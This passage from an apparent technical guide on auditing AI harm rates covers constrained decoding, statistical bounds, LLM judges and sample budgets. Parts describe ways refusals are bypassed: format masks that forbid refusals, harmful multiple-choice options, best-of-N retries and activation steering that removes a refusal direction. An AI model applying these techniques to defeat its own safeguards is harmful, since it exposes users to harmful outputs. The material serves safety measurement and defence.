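Angell and colleagues tested only models that answer directly, and only on single questions, not conversations. A reasoning model may write thousands of hidden tokens before its answer. This reasoning could help it refuse more consistently, or a rare turn in it could lead the model to comply. The studies of first tokens don't show which effect is larger, so an auditor of a frontier model has to measure its harm rate by sampling the deployed service.

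## Testing systems whose outputs are constrained during generation

Many products restrict what a model can write. Flight-booking software, for example, may need a date and two airport codes in a fixed format so that another program can read them. Developers enforce such restrictions through constrained generation, a set of methods that change training or decoding so that outputs meet a stated condition.

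These methods differ in what they guarantee. Some make a violating output impossible under any decoding rule. Others train a model to comply at a chosen rate, such as 99%, but that rate describes sampled outputs, and the most probable output can still violate the constraint. A third group searches for compliant outputs or repairs faulty ones, which often works but comes with no firm guarantee.

### Masking invalid tokens

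Masking works one token at a time. At each step, a checking program finds which tokens could still lead to a valid text, sets the probability of every other token to zero, and rescales the rest to sum to 1. The decoding rule then either samples from the allowed tokens or takes the most probable one. In both cases, the system can't complete an invalid text.

However, Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* that masking can fail to terminate, for instance when the model keeps opening brackets without closing them. If the service then cuts the answer off at a length limit, the user gets an invalid fragment.

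According to *ExtractBench* (2026), the structured-output modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all rely on masking. The developer supplies a schema listing the fields an answer must have, and the provider converts it into rules about which tokens are allowed. Each provider supports only part of JSON Schema, the language developers use to write these schemas. No model in the benchmark produced valid output for one 369-field schema for company filings.

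Enforcement also differs between vendors and versions, as *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) notes. An auditor should therefore run every output through an independent checker. The audit file should also include the schema, because the wording of a field's name can affect a model's performance. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) recommends reporting schemas, field names, decoding software and parsing rules.

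### How masking distorts the distribution

Masking removes invalid texts, but it also changes how often the valid ones appear. Suppose a model starts its answer with opening a 90% of the time and opening b 10%. Each opening has one valid ending, which the model writes 1% of the time after a and 99% after b.

Without a constraint, the valid text that starts with a has probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and the one that starts with b has probability 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099. These sum to 0.108, so the correct share of a among valid texts is 0.009 / 0.108, or 8.3%.

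The mask allows both openings at the first step because each can still lead to a valid text. It leaves their probabilities at 90% and 10%, then forces the valid ending, however improbable that ending was. The text that starts with "a" therefore appears in 90% of samples. Greedy decoding with the mask produces it every time.

The mask checks only whether a valid ending exists, while the correct probability also depends on how likely the model is to reach one. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves the formula:

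correct probability of a token = model's probability of the token × (chance of a valid text after adding it) / (chance of a valid text before adding it)

For opening a, this gives 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.108, which is again 8.3%.

Suppose the text starting with a is harmful. An auditor who samples the base model and discards invalid outputs will measure a harm rate of 8.3%, while users of the masked product get the harmful text 90% of the time. If the text starting with b is harmful instead, the auditor will measure 91.7%, while the masked product has a harm rate of 10% when it samples and zero under greedy decoding. Base model results can therefore understate or overstate the product's harm rate, so the audit must test the constrained system.

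Masking can distort the distribution even when the model assigns equal probability to all allowed texts. In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), the rules allow 17 equally probable strings of binary digits, of which only 00000 starts with 0. Masking produces that string half the time instead of one time in 17. In a smaller example from *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026), three equally probable strings end up with probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) extends the analysis to speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by having a small model draft tokens for a larger one to check.

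If nearly everything the model writes is already valid, masking invalid tokens changes very little. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) reports that constrained decoding consistently gave better task results than free generation when the prompt specified the format that the constraint enforced. Reasoning inside JSON could still do worse than free reasoning. These results measure task performance, so they don't show whether harm rates stay the same.

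### Keeping the model's own proportions

Rejection sampling draws complete texts from the unmodified model and discards invalid ones until a valid one appears. The texts it keeps occur in exactly the correct proportions. In the example with two openings, it needs about nine draws per valid text, but it can need far more. Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, had Llama-3.1-8B write test files for a database program, and only 2 of 500 were valid. Rejection sampling also fails with greedy decoding if the greedy text is invalid, because the program will draw and discard the same text forever.

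Adaptive rejection sampling avoids repeating failures. When the model writes an invalid text, the program finds the shortest opening that no valid text shares and excludes every text with that opening from future draws. Parys and colleagues' method, constrained adaptive rejection sampling (CARS), also excludes every invalid token the model could have chosen along the way.

In one example, valid texts are sums of 0s and 1s such as 1+0+1, and the model writes 0++, which is invalid. Adaptive rejection sampling then excludes all texts that begin with 0++, which removes about 9% of the total probability. CARS also excludes texts with other invalid beginnings, such as a plus sign, the digit 2 or 00, which removes more than 60%. The program then lowers the probability of each earlier token to account for the excluded endings, so the valid texts keep their correct relative probabilities.

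CARS needed 440 draws to collect 100 valid XML files, while plain and adaptive rejection sampling failed to collect 100 within 2,000. On a set of 1,034 questions that called for database queries, CARS answered 57.8% correctly and masking 52.5%, so the distortion from masking can lower accuracy in practice. Plain rejection sampling did about as well as CARS, at 57.6%, but needed nearly twice as many draws.

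CARS works poorly when a violation appears only late in the text. If a rule concerns the 20th token, for example, each failure excludes only a tiny part of the distribution. On one database-testing task, it ran out of draws before collecting 100 valid files.

Markov-chain sampling starts with a masked text and corrects the proportions gradually. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues' program cuts the current text at a random point, keeps the beginning and writes a new ending with masking. It then decides whether to replace the old text with the new one:

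acceptance probability = min(1, [P(new) × q(old, given new)] / [P(old) × q(new, given old)])

P is the model's own probability of a text, and q is the probability of proposing one text when the other is the current one. If the program rejects the proposed text, it keeps the current one. Every text in the chain is valid, and with enough steps their proportions approach the correct ones.

If the program always rewrites the whole text in the example with two openings, it accepts every proposed move from a to b, because the ratio is 99. The ratio for the reverse move is 1/99, so it accepts about 1% of those proposals. The share of a falls from 90% at the start to 34% after 10 steps and 8.6% after 50. A chain that stops early therefore produces valid texts but the wrong harm rate, so the auditor has to use the same number of steps as the product.

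Another approach estimates the chance of a valid ending directly. The developer writes the constraint as an automaton, a set of states that a program moves between as it reads each token. Some states are marked as valid places to end. Sun and Meel (2026), in *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*, multiply each token's probability by the estimated chance that the text will end validly if that token comes next. Calculating this chance exactly would require summing over all the language model's possible continuations, so they train a much simpler statistical model, called a hidden Markov model, to imitate the language model and use it to make the estimate.

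Sun and Meel tested 500 constraints, such as requiring a keyword to appear on both sides of the word "and". With the small open model Gemma-4-E2B, their method and masking both met all 500, while the unconstrained model met 45%. An automatic judge rated the quality of their method's texts at 2.48 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 1.84 for masking. In one masked text, the model finished a normal sentence and then repeated the word "end" 46 times before it met the constraint. Their method was slower, at about 28 seconds per text instead of 2.5.

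Sun and Meel also prove a limit on the error of their estimates relative to the hidden Markov model. The limit doesn't cover the gap between that model and the language model, so the proportions of safe and harmful texts can still be wrong. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) applies automata to diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once. It proves that the samples at each step exactly follow the diffusion model's predictions for that step, restricted to valid texts.

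### Flow models trained to a compliance rate

A flow model starts from random noise and moves it step by step in learned directions until it becomes an output, such as a molecule or an image. Huan, Lu and Aeron (2026), in *Primal-Dual Flow Matching for Sample-Wise Constrained Generation*, train such models to meet a condition with probability at least b. The goal is to find the distribution P that stays closest to the distribution Q of the training data:

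minimise KL(Q‖P), subject to P(output meets the condition) ≥ b

If the share of training data that complies is below the required share b, the ideal model multiplies the probability of each compliant output by one factor and that of each violating output by another. Suppose 96% of the data complies and b is 99.5%. Each violating output then keeps one eighth of its original probability, whether the violation is mild or severe, and the ideal model still breaks the condition on average once in 200 draws.

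Training repeats three steps. The program first trains a second network to predict, from a half-finished output, whether the finished one will comply. It then adjusts the flow model to raise that prediction while still matching the data. Finally, it measures compliance on new samples and gives the condition more weight if the rate is below b and less if it is above. The method needs only a yes or no for each output, so the condition can be anything a program can check.

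Huan and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that compliance is at least b minus an error term. The error shrinks as the network approaches the ideal solution, but an auditor still has to measure the actual compliance rate.

| Task | Target b | Ordinary flow model | Model trained to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in two squares | 99.5% | 96.37% | 99.51% |
| Fingerprint images | 99% | 72.74% | 99.28% |
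| Chaotic system, clean data | 98% | 14.19% | 97.74% |
| Chaotic system, degraded data | 90% | 9.82% | 90.48% |
| Molecules | 60% | 32.77% | 48.75% |

Four of the models met their targets or fell short by at most half a percentage point, but the molecule model missed its target by 11 points. A stated target is therefore not evidence of compliance, and neither is clean training data. All the clean data for the chaotic system obeyed the system's equation, but only 14.19% of the ordinary model's outputs did.

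The compliance rate also applies only to sampled outputs. In the first task, the allowed points lie in two squares on opposite sides of the origin. The average point, (0, 0), lies in neither square, so a product that returned the average would break the condition every time.

### Searching for compliant outputs and repairing faulty ones

*Search-Augmented Masked Diffusion Models for Constrained Generation* (Ta, Velasquez and colleagues, 2026) adds a search to a diffusion model that fills in a blank sequence over several steps. At each step, the program draws several complete candidates and keeps the one that violates the constraints least. It then changes one token at a time as long as this reduces the violation, up to a set number of rounds. The model fixes some of the resulting tokens in place and moves to the next step.

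A perfect score on one task gives little assurance about another. In one test, all 1,024 peptides, or short chains of amino acids, met every condition in each of five runs. But when the program designed transfer RNA, a molecule that cells use to build proteins, only about 719 of 1,024 sequences were new, distinct and fully compliant, up from about 25 without the search. Another test used Boolean satisfiability puzzles, which are solved by finding a set of true or false values that meets a list of conditions. The search raised the share of solved puzzles from 9.6% to 76.0%, although an ordinary language model of the same size solved 86.1%.

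*Improved Constrained Generation by Bridging Pretrained Generative Models* (Liang, Naderiparizi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small additional network that steers a diffusion model away from violations. In a simulation of balls bouncing in a box, the rate at which balls overlapped fell from 38.12% to 0.01%. With a flow model instead, it fell from 29.17% to 2.35%. In predictions of real traffic, the rate of vehicles leaving the road fell from 8.12% to 0.44%. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that some violations may remain.

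Both methods need a program that measures violations, so a developer can also run that program on the finished output and discard anything that fails. This is a form of rejection sampling, and it prevents any output that breaks the written condition from reaching the user. At the success rate for transfer RNA, it would take about 1.4 draws per accepted sequence. The same final check works for Huan and colleagues' flow models. An auditor should ask whether the product includes this check and what it does if no candidate passes in time.

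### Harmful answers in a valid format

An output can fit the required format and still be harmful. A mask that guarantees valid JSON doesn't check whether the fields contain bomb-making instructions, and it can even prevent a refusal. The model discussed earlier starts with a refusal phrase with probability 0.999. Otherwise it starts with a helpful phrase, after which it gives a harmful answer 80% of the time. If the format allows any text that starts with the helpful phrase but doesn't allow the refusal, the harm rate rises from 0.08% to 80%. Rejection sampling would also give 80%, even though it preserves the model's relative probabilities among the allowed outputs.

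Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem in *When Choices Become Risks*, using multiple-choice questions. They wrote 300 harmful questions in Chinese, translated them into English and gave each one four harmful answer options. They tested 14 models on the questions in seven formats, from an open question to versions that required a choice and an explanation.

With open questions, an average of 4.7% of answers in Chinese and 5.0% in English were severely harmful, meaning they contained usable steps or details. When the models had to choose an option and explain the choice, the rates rose to 53.4% and 51.7%. These figures exclude answers that gave only the letter of an option.

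The effect varied greatly between models. Chen and colleagues also used a broader measure, which counts any answer that substantively endorses a harmful option. On the English questions, GPT-5's highest rate in any format was 4.3%, while DeepSeek-V3.2's was 96.7%. But GPT-5 reached 82.7% on a set of Chinese questions it had generated, so a low rate on one set may not carry over to another.

Much of the effect comes from the harmful options. When Chen and colleagues replaced them with harmless ones, the rate of severely harmful answers in four models fell from 26.7–71.0% to at most 2.0%. The models still chose options, so the multiple-choice format alone doesn't explain the harm. An auditor should test a product with the kinds of options it will actually offer.

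Developers can also give the model a way to refuse. Adding a fifth option, "I refuse to answer", reduced the broader rate from 34.3% to 1.3% for GPT-4o and from 96.7% to 6.7% for DeepSeek-V3.2, but only from 70.0% to 64.7% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Chen and colleagues set the temperature to 0 wherever they could, so they tested many of the models on their modal outputs. Those tests don't show how often the same models' sampled answers would be harmful. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may behave differently.

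The study requested the format in the prompt and didn't use masking, so Llama-3.1-8B could still refuse in free text. It did so for a third of the questions that had the fifth option. A mask that allowed only the listed options would have made those refusals impossible. An auditor of a masked product should check that every format includes a valid way to refuse, and should test harmful requests in each one.

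### Which test suits which method

An auditor usually has to test separately for compliance with the constraint and for harmful content. If a method makes violations impossible, it can support a ban on them, which the auditor verifies by inspecting the mechanism, as with a controller restricted to safe settings. A compliance rate supports only a limit on the probability of violation.

| Method | Test of the constraint | Test for harmful content |
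|---|---|---|
| Masking | Inspect the rules and the checking program, and look for cut-off outputs | Sampled, with the mask on and the product's own formats; greedy if the product uses greedy decoding |
| Rejection sampling and CARS | Inspect the checking program and what happens when the draws run out | Sampled, through the product; valid samples from the base model with the same settings give the same rate |
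| Markov-chain sampling | Inspect the rules and the checking program | Sampled, with the product's own number of steps |
| Automaton with completion probabilities | Inspect the automaton and what happens after a time-out | Sampled, on the full system |
| Flow model trained to a compliance rate | Sampled, with new starting noise for each draw; record how severe each violation is | Sampled, on the same outputs |
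| Search and repair | Sampled, separately for each task and with the product's own search settings; inspect any final check | Sampled, after the search or repair |

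## Choosing how many samples to draw and what to report

A sampled test can produce three figures, each useful for a different decision. In the table, p is the harm rate of one input.

| Figure | Formula | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm rate | Mean of p over all inputs | Whether the total harm expected in deployment is acceptable |
| Harm rate of one input | p | Whether a dangerous request meets its own limit, and which requests need repair |
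| Chance of at least one harmful output in k tries | 1 − (1 − p)^k, averaged over inputs | Whether a persistent user would succeed, and whether to restrict repeated tries |

The average rate of harmful answers predicts harm in deployment only if the auditor knows how often users send harmful requests. Suppose a model answers 2% of harmful requests harmfully, and one message in 10,000 is a harmful request. A service that receives a billion messages a day would then produce about 2,000 harmful answers a day on average.

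Two models with the same average rate of harmful answers can need very different remedies. Suppose one model answers each of 100 requests harmfully 1% of the time, while another always answers one of them harmfully and never the other 99. Both average 1%, but blocking a single request would fix the second model and barely change the first. An auditor could tell them apart by drawing 100 samples per request, because the first model would give at least one harmful answer to about 63% of the requests, and the second to only 1%.

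The example also shows why an auditor can't put the average harm rate into the formula for k tries. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, calculate the chance for each input and then average the results. When an input has b samples, s of them harmful, and b is at least k, an unbiased estimate is

chance in k tries = 1 − C(b − s, k) / C(b, k)

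where C(b, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of b. With two harmful outputs in 1,000 samples, the estimated chance in 100 tries is 19%.

All these formulas assume that the tries are independent and that p stays fixed. They don't cover a user who rewrites the request after each refusal, so the danger from such a user may be higher than the calculated value.

### What a clean test rules out

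Suppose an auditor draws n samples for one input and finds no harmful output. If the harm rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

With 300 clean samples, the bound is about 1%. With 10,000 it is about 0.03%, which still allows 300 harmful outputs in a million such requests.

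When some outputs are harmful, Scholten and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the harm rate at which that few harmful outputs, or fewer, would occur only 5% of the time. For s harmful outputs in n samples, it equals the 95% quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and n − s, which spreadsheet programs can calculate. With 300 samples, the bound is 1.0% if no outputs are harmful, 1.6% if one is, and 2.1% if two are.

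An auditor can use the same calculation to plan a test. Showing with 95% confidence that a harm rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 samples with no harmful outputs. But a system with a harm rate of 1 in 2,000 would pass that test only 22% of the time, and even one with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would fail about one test in four. If the auditor allows one harmful output, the test needs about 4,740 samples, and the system with a rate of 1 in 10,000 passes 92% of the time. The auditor has to fix the number of samples in advance, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if sampling continues until the result looks good.

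The 95% confidence level also applies to one input at a time. If an auditor calculates bounds for 300 inputs, as many as 15 of them may be wrong on average. To be 95% confident in all 300 at once, the auditor can divide the 5% error allowance by 300. A bound of 1% then requires 866 clean samples per input instead of 299, for a total of about 260,000.

Pooling samples across requests is a more serious mistake. Suppose an auditor picks 100 requests at random from a large population, draws 100 samples for each, and finds nothing harmful. The result supports a bound of only about 3% on the population's average harm rate, not the 0.03% that 10,000 independent samples would support. If 2% of the population's requests always produced harm, a random set of 100 would miss all of them 13% of the time, however many samples the auditor drew for each.

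Miller (2024) warns in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that repeated answers to one question are not independent draws from the population of questions. The auditor should therefore average the samples for each input, then calculate the standard error (how far an estimate typically falls from the true value) across those averages. The calculation should also account for groups of related inputs, such as twenty-five rewordings of one harmful request. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for the grouping made the standard error three times as large.

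### Bounds for graded harm

For judges that grade outputs from 0 to 1, Scholten and colleagues use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which holds for any distribution of scores. With 95% confidence, and for every threshold t at once,

P(score > t) ≤ share of samples above t + √(ln 20 / 2n)

The added margin is about 7 percentage points for 300 samples and 1.2 points for 10,000. If 2% of 10,000 outputs score above 0.5, the probability of such an output is at most 3.2%.

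Because the bound covers all thresholds, an auditor can look at the scores before deciding which threshold matters. But this requires far more samples when harm is rare. Cutting the margin to 0.1 percentage points would take about 1.5 million samples, whereas 2,995 samples with no harmful output give a Clopper–Pearson upper bound of 0.1% at a single threshold. An auditor concerned about severe harm should therefore choose the threshold in advance and record only whether each score crosses it.

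Scholten and colleagues also bound the average score. For a judge with a few evenly spaced grades, the upper bound is close to the sample average plus a similar margin, about 1.4 points for 10,000 samples.

### Why lowering the temperature does not remove the noise

Sampling makes test results vary from run to run. Miller advises against reducing this variation by lowering the temperature or switching to greedy decoding, unless the purpose is to study the model at the new temperature.

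His argument splits the variance of a test score into two parts. One part comes from differences between questions, and the other from the randomness of repeated answers to the same question. For n questions with K answers each,

variance of the average = (variance between questions + variance within questions / K) / n

Suppose each answer is a single token, right or wrong, and the probability of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the variance within questions averages 1/6. Greedy decoding removes the variance within questions, but it rounds every probability to 0 or 1, which raises the variance between questions to 1/4.

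With one answer per question, the sampled test has a total variance of 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4, the same as with greedy decoding. Sampling two answers per question cuts the variance by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half. Repeating the greedy test doesn't reduce its variance.

The rounding is a bigger problem when it shifts the average. If a single token decides whether an answer is harmful, greedy decoding turns a harm rate of 10% into 0% and one of 60% into 100%. In a second example, Miller spreads the probabilities evenly between 1/3 and 1, and greedy decoding raises the average score from 2/3 to 3/4. For a model with safety training, the error will usually make it look safer than it is. If harm rates are spread evenly between 0 and 20%, the true average is 10%, but the average under greedy decoding is 0%.

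If a single token determines whether a response counts as harmful and the provider reveals token probabilities, the auditor can calculate the harm rate from those probabilities without sampling noise. Few safety questions can be decided by one token, and the method doesn't work for models that reason before they answer.

### Importance sampling for rare outputs

Direct sampling becomes expensive when harmful outputs are rare. At a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, an auditor needs about a million samples to see 100 harmful outputs. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events. They sample from a version of the model that is more prone to harm, and then give each output a weight that corrects for the change:

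harm rate ≈ (1/n) × sum over samples of [p(y) / q(y)] × h(y)

Here p(y) is the probability that the original model writes the text y, q(y) is the probability that the altered model does, and h(y) is 1 if the judge calls the text harmful and 0 otherwise.

In the earlier example, a model starts with a helpful phrase with probability 0.001 and then gives a harmful answer 80% of the time, for a harm rate of 0.08%. A set of 500 direct samples has a 67% chance of containing no harmful answers. Suppose an altered version starts with the helpful phrase half the time and otherwise behaves the same. About 200 of 500 samples from it will be harmful, each with a weight of 0.001 / 0.5, or 0.002. The estimate is 200 × 0.002 / 500, which is again 0.08%, with a standard error of about a twentieth of that.

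Angell and colleagues build their altered models by activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals as it generates text. They compare those signals on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusing, then partly remove it. In practice, too little steering yields few harmful outputs, and too much yields texts that the original model would hardly ever produce, so a few large weights can dominate the estimate.

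To limit this problem, they mix the altered model's token probabilities with the original's, and they can also have the altered model write only the opening and the original write the rest. They use a tenth of the requests to choose the best settings, then apply those settings to all the requests.

This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling to produce matching estimates, and it could estimate harm rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. It also worked on harmless questions that might lead a model to flatter the user or invent facts, with the largest gains where such answers were rarest.

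The auditor needs the model's weights, so an outsider can't use this method through the APIs of the leading hosted models, though a provider could run it internally. The probabilities p(y) must come from the deployed decoding rule, including any top-p or top-k limit.

Low estimates need particular care because the altered model may rarely produce some kind of harm that the original can produce. The samples may then contain none of it, and the estimate will usually be too low. Angell and colleagues report a harm rate of 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, which no direct test could realistically check. Estimates near 1 in 1,000 are easier to trust because the auditor can compare some of them with a few thousand direct samples. The Clopper–Pearson formula doesn't apply to weighted samples, so the auditor needs to calculate the reported uncertainty another way.

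### Predicting many tries from few

Users may try a request far more often than an auditor can. A simple forecast of the chance of at least one harmful output in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the share of harmful outputs the auditor observed, but this fails badly when harm is rare. If a request has a harm rate of 1 in 500, an auditor who draws 100 samples has an 82% chance of seeing no harmful output and therefore forecasting zero risk. The true chance of at least one harmful output in 1,000 tries is 86%.

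A better forecast looks at all the requests together. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that harm rates across requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. They choose the parameters that best explain the number of harmful outputs per request. The parameter α describes how strongly the requests crowd near zero, which determines how fast the risk grows. For large numbers of tries,

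share failing in N tries ≈ 1 − (1 − share failing in n tries) × (n/N)^α

Suppose 40% of requests produced at least one harmful output in 100 tries, and the fitted α is 0.3. The forecast is then that 70% of requests would do so in 1,000 tries and 85% in 10,000.

Feng and colleagues tested their forecasts on 159 harmful requests with 12 combinations of model, prompting method and judge. Using 100 tries per request, their forecasts for 1,000 tries were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple method. The forecasts also matter for ranking prompting methods, because one that succeeded less often than another on a single try had overtaken it by 15 tries.

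The remaining errors tend to understate the risk, which is the dangerous kind of error in a safety audit. In the worst of the 12 cases, the method forecast 82.5% when the true figure was 88.6%. The Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in nine cases. It fit poorly where unusually many requests had harm rates close to 0 or 1.

Kazdan and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to coding problems, mathematics problems and harmful requests. The curve was more accurate than an older method, which extends a straight line on logarithmic scales and sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. But they could check its forecasts only against 10,000 attempts per problem, and they acknowledge that large AI companies need forecasts for far more.

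A Beta curve also pushes the forecast towards 100% as the number of tries grows, because it assumes that no request has a harm rate of exactly zero. This will exaggerate the long-run risk if a filter makes some harmful outputs impossible. If the auditor has seen no harmful outputs, there is no harm data to fit the curve to, and the Clopper–Pearson bound is the appropriate basis for a forecast. For example, 300 clean samples are consistent with a harm rate of 1%, which would mean a 63% chance of at least one harmful output in 100 tries.

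Auditors may also want to forecast the highest harm rate among requests they haven't tested. If a share F of test requests has a harm rate at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of m new requests exceeds it is 1 − F^m. With 1% of requests above the threshold, the chance for 500 new requests is over 99%. Angell and colleagues found such forecasts accurate when they used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the other 70%. However, nearly every original request had rewordings in both groups, so this result is only weak evidence that the forecasts would be accurate for new topics.

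### When the judge raises false alarms

A judge that is accurate enough for a one-sample test can be too inaccurate for a test with thousands of samples. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of safe outputs, the probability of at least one false alarm in 10,000 samples is 99.995%, so a safe model would appear to fail on practically every request. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the model would appear to fail on 63% of requests.

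False alarms don't explain all the failures that Angell and colleagues found. Their judge flagged none of the 10,000 samples for 82% of the requests they gave to Olmo-3-7B, so its false-alarm rate on those outputs must have been far below 0.1%. The rate may be higher for other models, whose answers are worded differently.

The effect on a harm rate follows from a formula that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives for automatic judges:

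measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

If 0.01% of outputs are harmful, and the judge catches 90% of them (its sensitivity) but also flags 0.1% of harmless outputs (its false-alarm rate), the measured harm rate is about 0.11%, eleven times the true rate.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, reverse the formula to estimate the true rate:

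corrected rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

The auditor needs human-labeled outputs to estimate the judge's two error rates, and the final confidence interval must include the uncertainty in both. The correction can be large. If a judge flags 30% of all outputs and is known to flag 30% of safe ones, the corrected harm rate is zero.

The correction works well when harm is common but poorly when it is rare. Suppose the judge flagged one of 1,000 outputs that people found to be safe. The false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 0.003% to 0.56%, so a measured harm rate of 0.11% might be due entirely to false alarms or hardly at all.

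For rare harm, it is better to have people read every flagged output. In the example above, 10,000 samples produce about 11 flags, of which one is real. Reading them takes minutes, and the auditor can then calculate the bound from the confirmed count.

Human review of flagged outputs doesn't find the harm that the judge missed. Reading unflagged outputs at random is inefficient, since finding no harm in 300 of them only shows that fewer than about 1% are harmful. The auditor can instead measure how often the judge catches harm by testing it on outputs that people have already confirmed as harmful, perhaps from a steered model like the one used for importance sampling. One confirmed harmful output in 10,000 gives an upper bound of 0.047% on the rate of harmful outputs that the judge catches. If the judge catches 90% of harmful outputs, dividing this bound by 0.9 gives an upper bound of about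 0.053% for all harmful outputs.

Judges can do much worse than these examples assume. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people found that only 1,437 (22%) of 6,642 outputs flagged as harmful by an automatic judge were harmful. Angell and colleagues used the same judge with an equivalent threshold. Most of the prompting methods altered the requests to get around refusals, which can produce strange text that judges misclassify, so the 22% shouldn't be applied to plain requests.

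Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these outputs. Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because they often agreed on the wrong verdict. The paper recommends collecting several flagged outputs per request. If each has a 22% chance of being truly harmful and the errors are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one of ten is harmful. The errors are probably not independent when the outputs answer the same request, so people still need to read the outputs, but the calculation is a reason to give them more to read.

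### Dividing a fixed budget

An auditor who can afford 10,000 samples has to choose between testing more inputs and testing each one more often. For the average harm rate, *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) gives a formula that applies when new inputs cost nothing extra. With T samples in total and M per input,

variance of the average = (M × variance between inputs + variance within inputs) / T

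The variance grows with M, so one sample per input is best. The table shows the disadvantages of this choice in other respects. It assumes that a tenth of all inputs have a harm rate of 20% and the rest have a rate of zero, for an average of 2%.

| Inputs × samples for each | Standard error of the average | Chance that a tested 20% input shows any harm | Upper bound for an input with no harmful outputs |
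|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 × 1 | 0.14 points | 20% | 95% |
| 1,000 × 10 | 0.23 points | 89% | 26% |
| 100 × 100 | 0.61 points | Nearly 100% | 3% |
| 10 × 1,000 | 1.9 points | Nearly 100% | 0.3% |

No row is best for every purpose. With one sample per input, the auditor can estimate the average very precisely but learns almost nothing about any one input. With 1,000 samples for each of ten inputs, the error in the estimated average could be nearly as large as the average itself.

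Splitting the budget works better. The auditor could draw one sample for each of 4,000 different inputs to estimate the average failure rate with a standard error of 0.22 percentage points. The other 6,000 samples could go to the 20 most dangerous requests, with 300 each. If a request produces no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1%, or 2% if the auditor wants 95% confidence in all 20 bounds together.

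In this example, drawing two samples for each of 2,000 inputs in the first part raises the standard error by only about 9% and lets the auditor see how much of the variation comes from the model's randomness. Larsen found that a single sample matched the verdict from many samples 92.4% of the time, and recommends at least three samples per prompt. Three samples help to identify a model's usual behaviour, but they are far too few for rare harm, since three harmless samples leave an upper bound of 63% on the probability of harm.

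Auditors often have a fixed set of inputs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) examined this problem on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Asking every question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from a plan that added new questions first, then new prompt wordings once the questions ran out. Rewording should be at least as useful in a safety audit, because it can strongly change a request's harm rate.

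The auditor can also give some inputs more samples than others. *Position* (2025) describes a two-step method called Neyman allocation, in which the auditor runs a small pilot, then gives each input further samples in proportion to the standard deviation of its pilot results. This works well for estimating an average, but less well when harm is rare. An input with no harmful outputs in the pilot has an estimated standard deviation of zero and gets no further samples, even if its true harm rate is 5%. A safety audit should therefore guarantee every input a minimum number of samples.

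To forecast results over many tries, Kazdan and colleagues always sample next from the inputs with the fewest successes so far, where a success in an audit is a harmful output. They do this because the forecast depends mainly on harm rates close to zero. In simulations, this method did at least as well as sampling all inputs equally, and it gained the most when a few inputs were much harder to succeed on than the rest.

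For the same kind of forecast, Feng and colleagues compared ways to divide about 800 tries among requests. Ten tries on each of 80 requests gave an average error of 2.98 points. The error was 3.46 points with 20 tries on each of 40 requests and 3.42 with five tries on each of 159. With ten times the budget, using all 159 requests worked best, although the differences were small.

The evidence that careful allocation saves money comes mostly from tests of ability. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) divided 1,100 outputs between new tasks and repeated runs on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. Their confidence intervals were narrower than those from uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, by a median of 30.6%. Harmful outputs are usually much rarer than wrong programs, so an auditor should run a pilot before counting on a similar saving.

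If the audit compares a new model with an older one, both should get the same inputs. Miller recommends calculating the difference in scores for each input, then the standard error of those differences. In his example, where the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this cuts the variance by a third without requiring more samples.

Auditors who draw more samples for inputs that failed a first round should estimate those inputs' harm rates from the new samples alone, which give an unbiased estimate. Suppose 1,000 inputs each have a harm rate of 1%, and the auditor draws one sample for each. About ten will fail. If the auditor then draws nine more samples for each of those inputs and all are clean, combining the two rounds gives a harm rate of 10%, ten times the true figure.

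## Testing capabilities and agents that act over many steps

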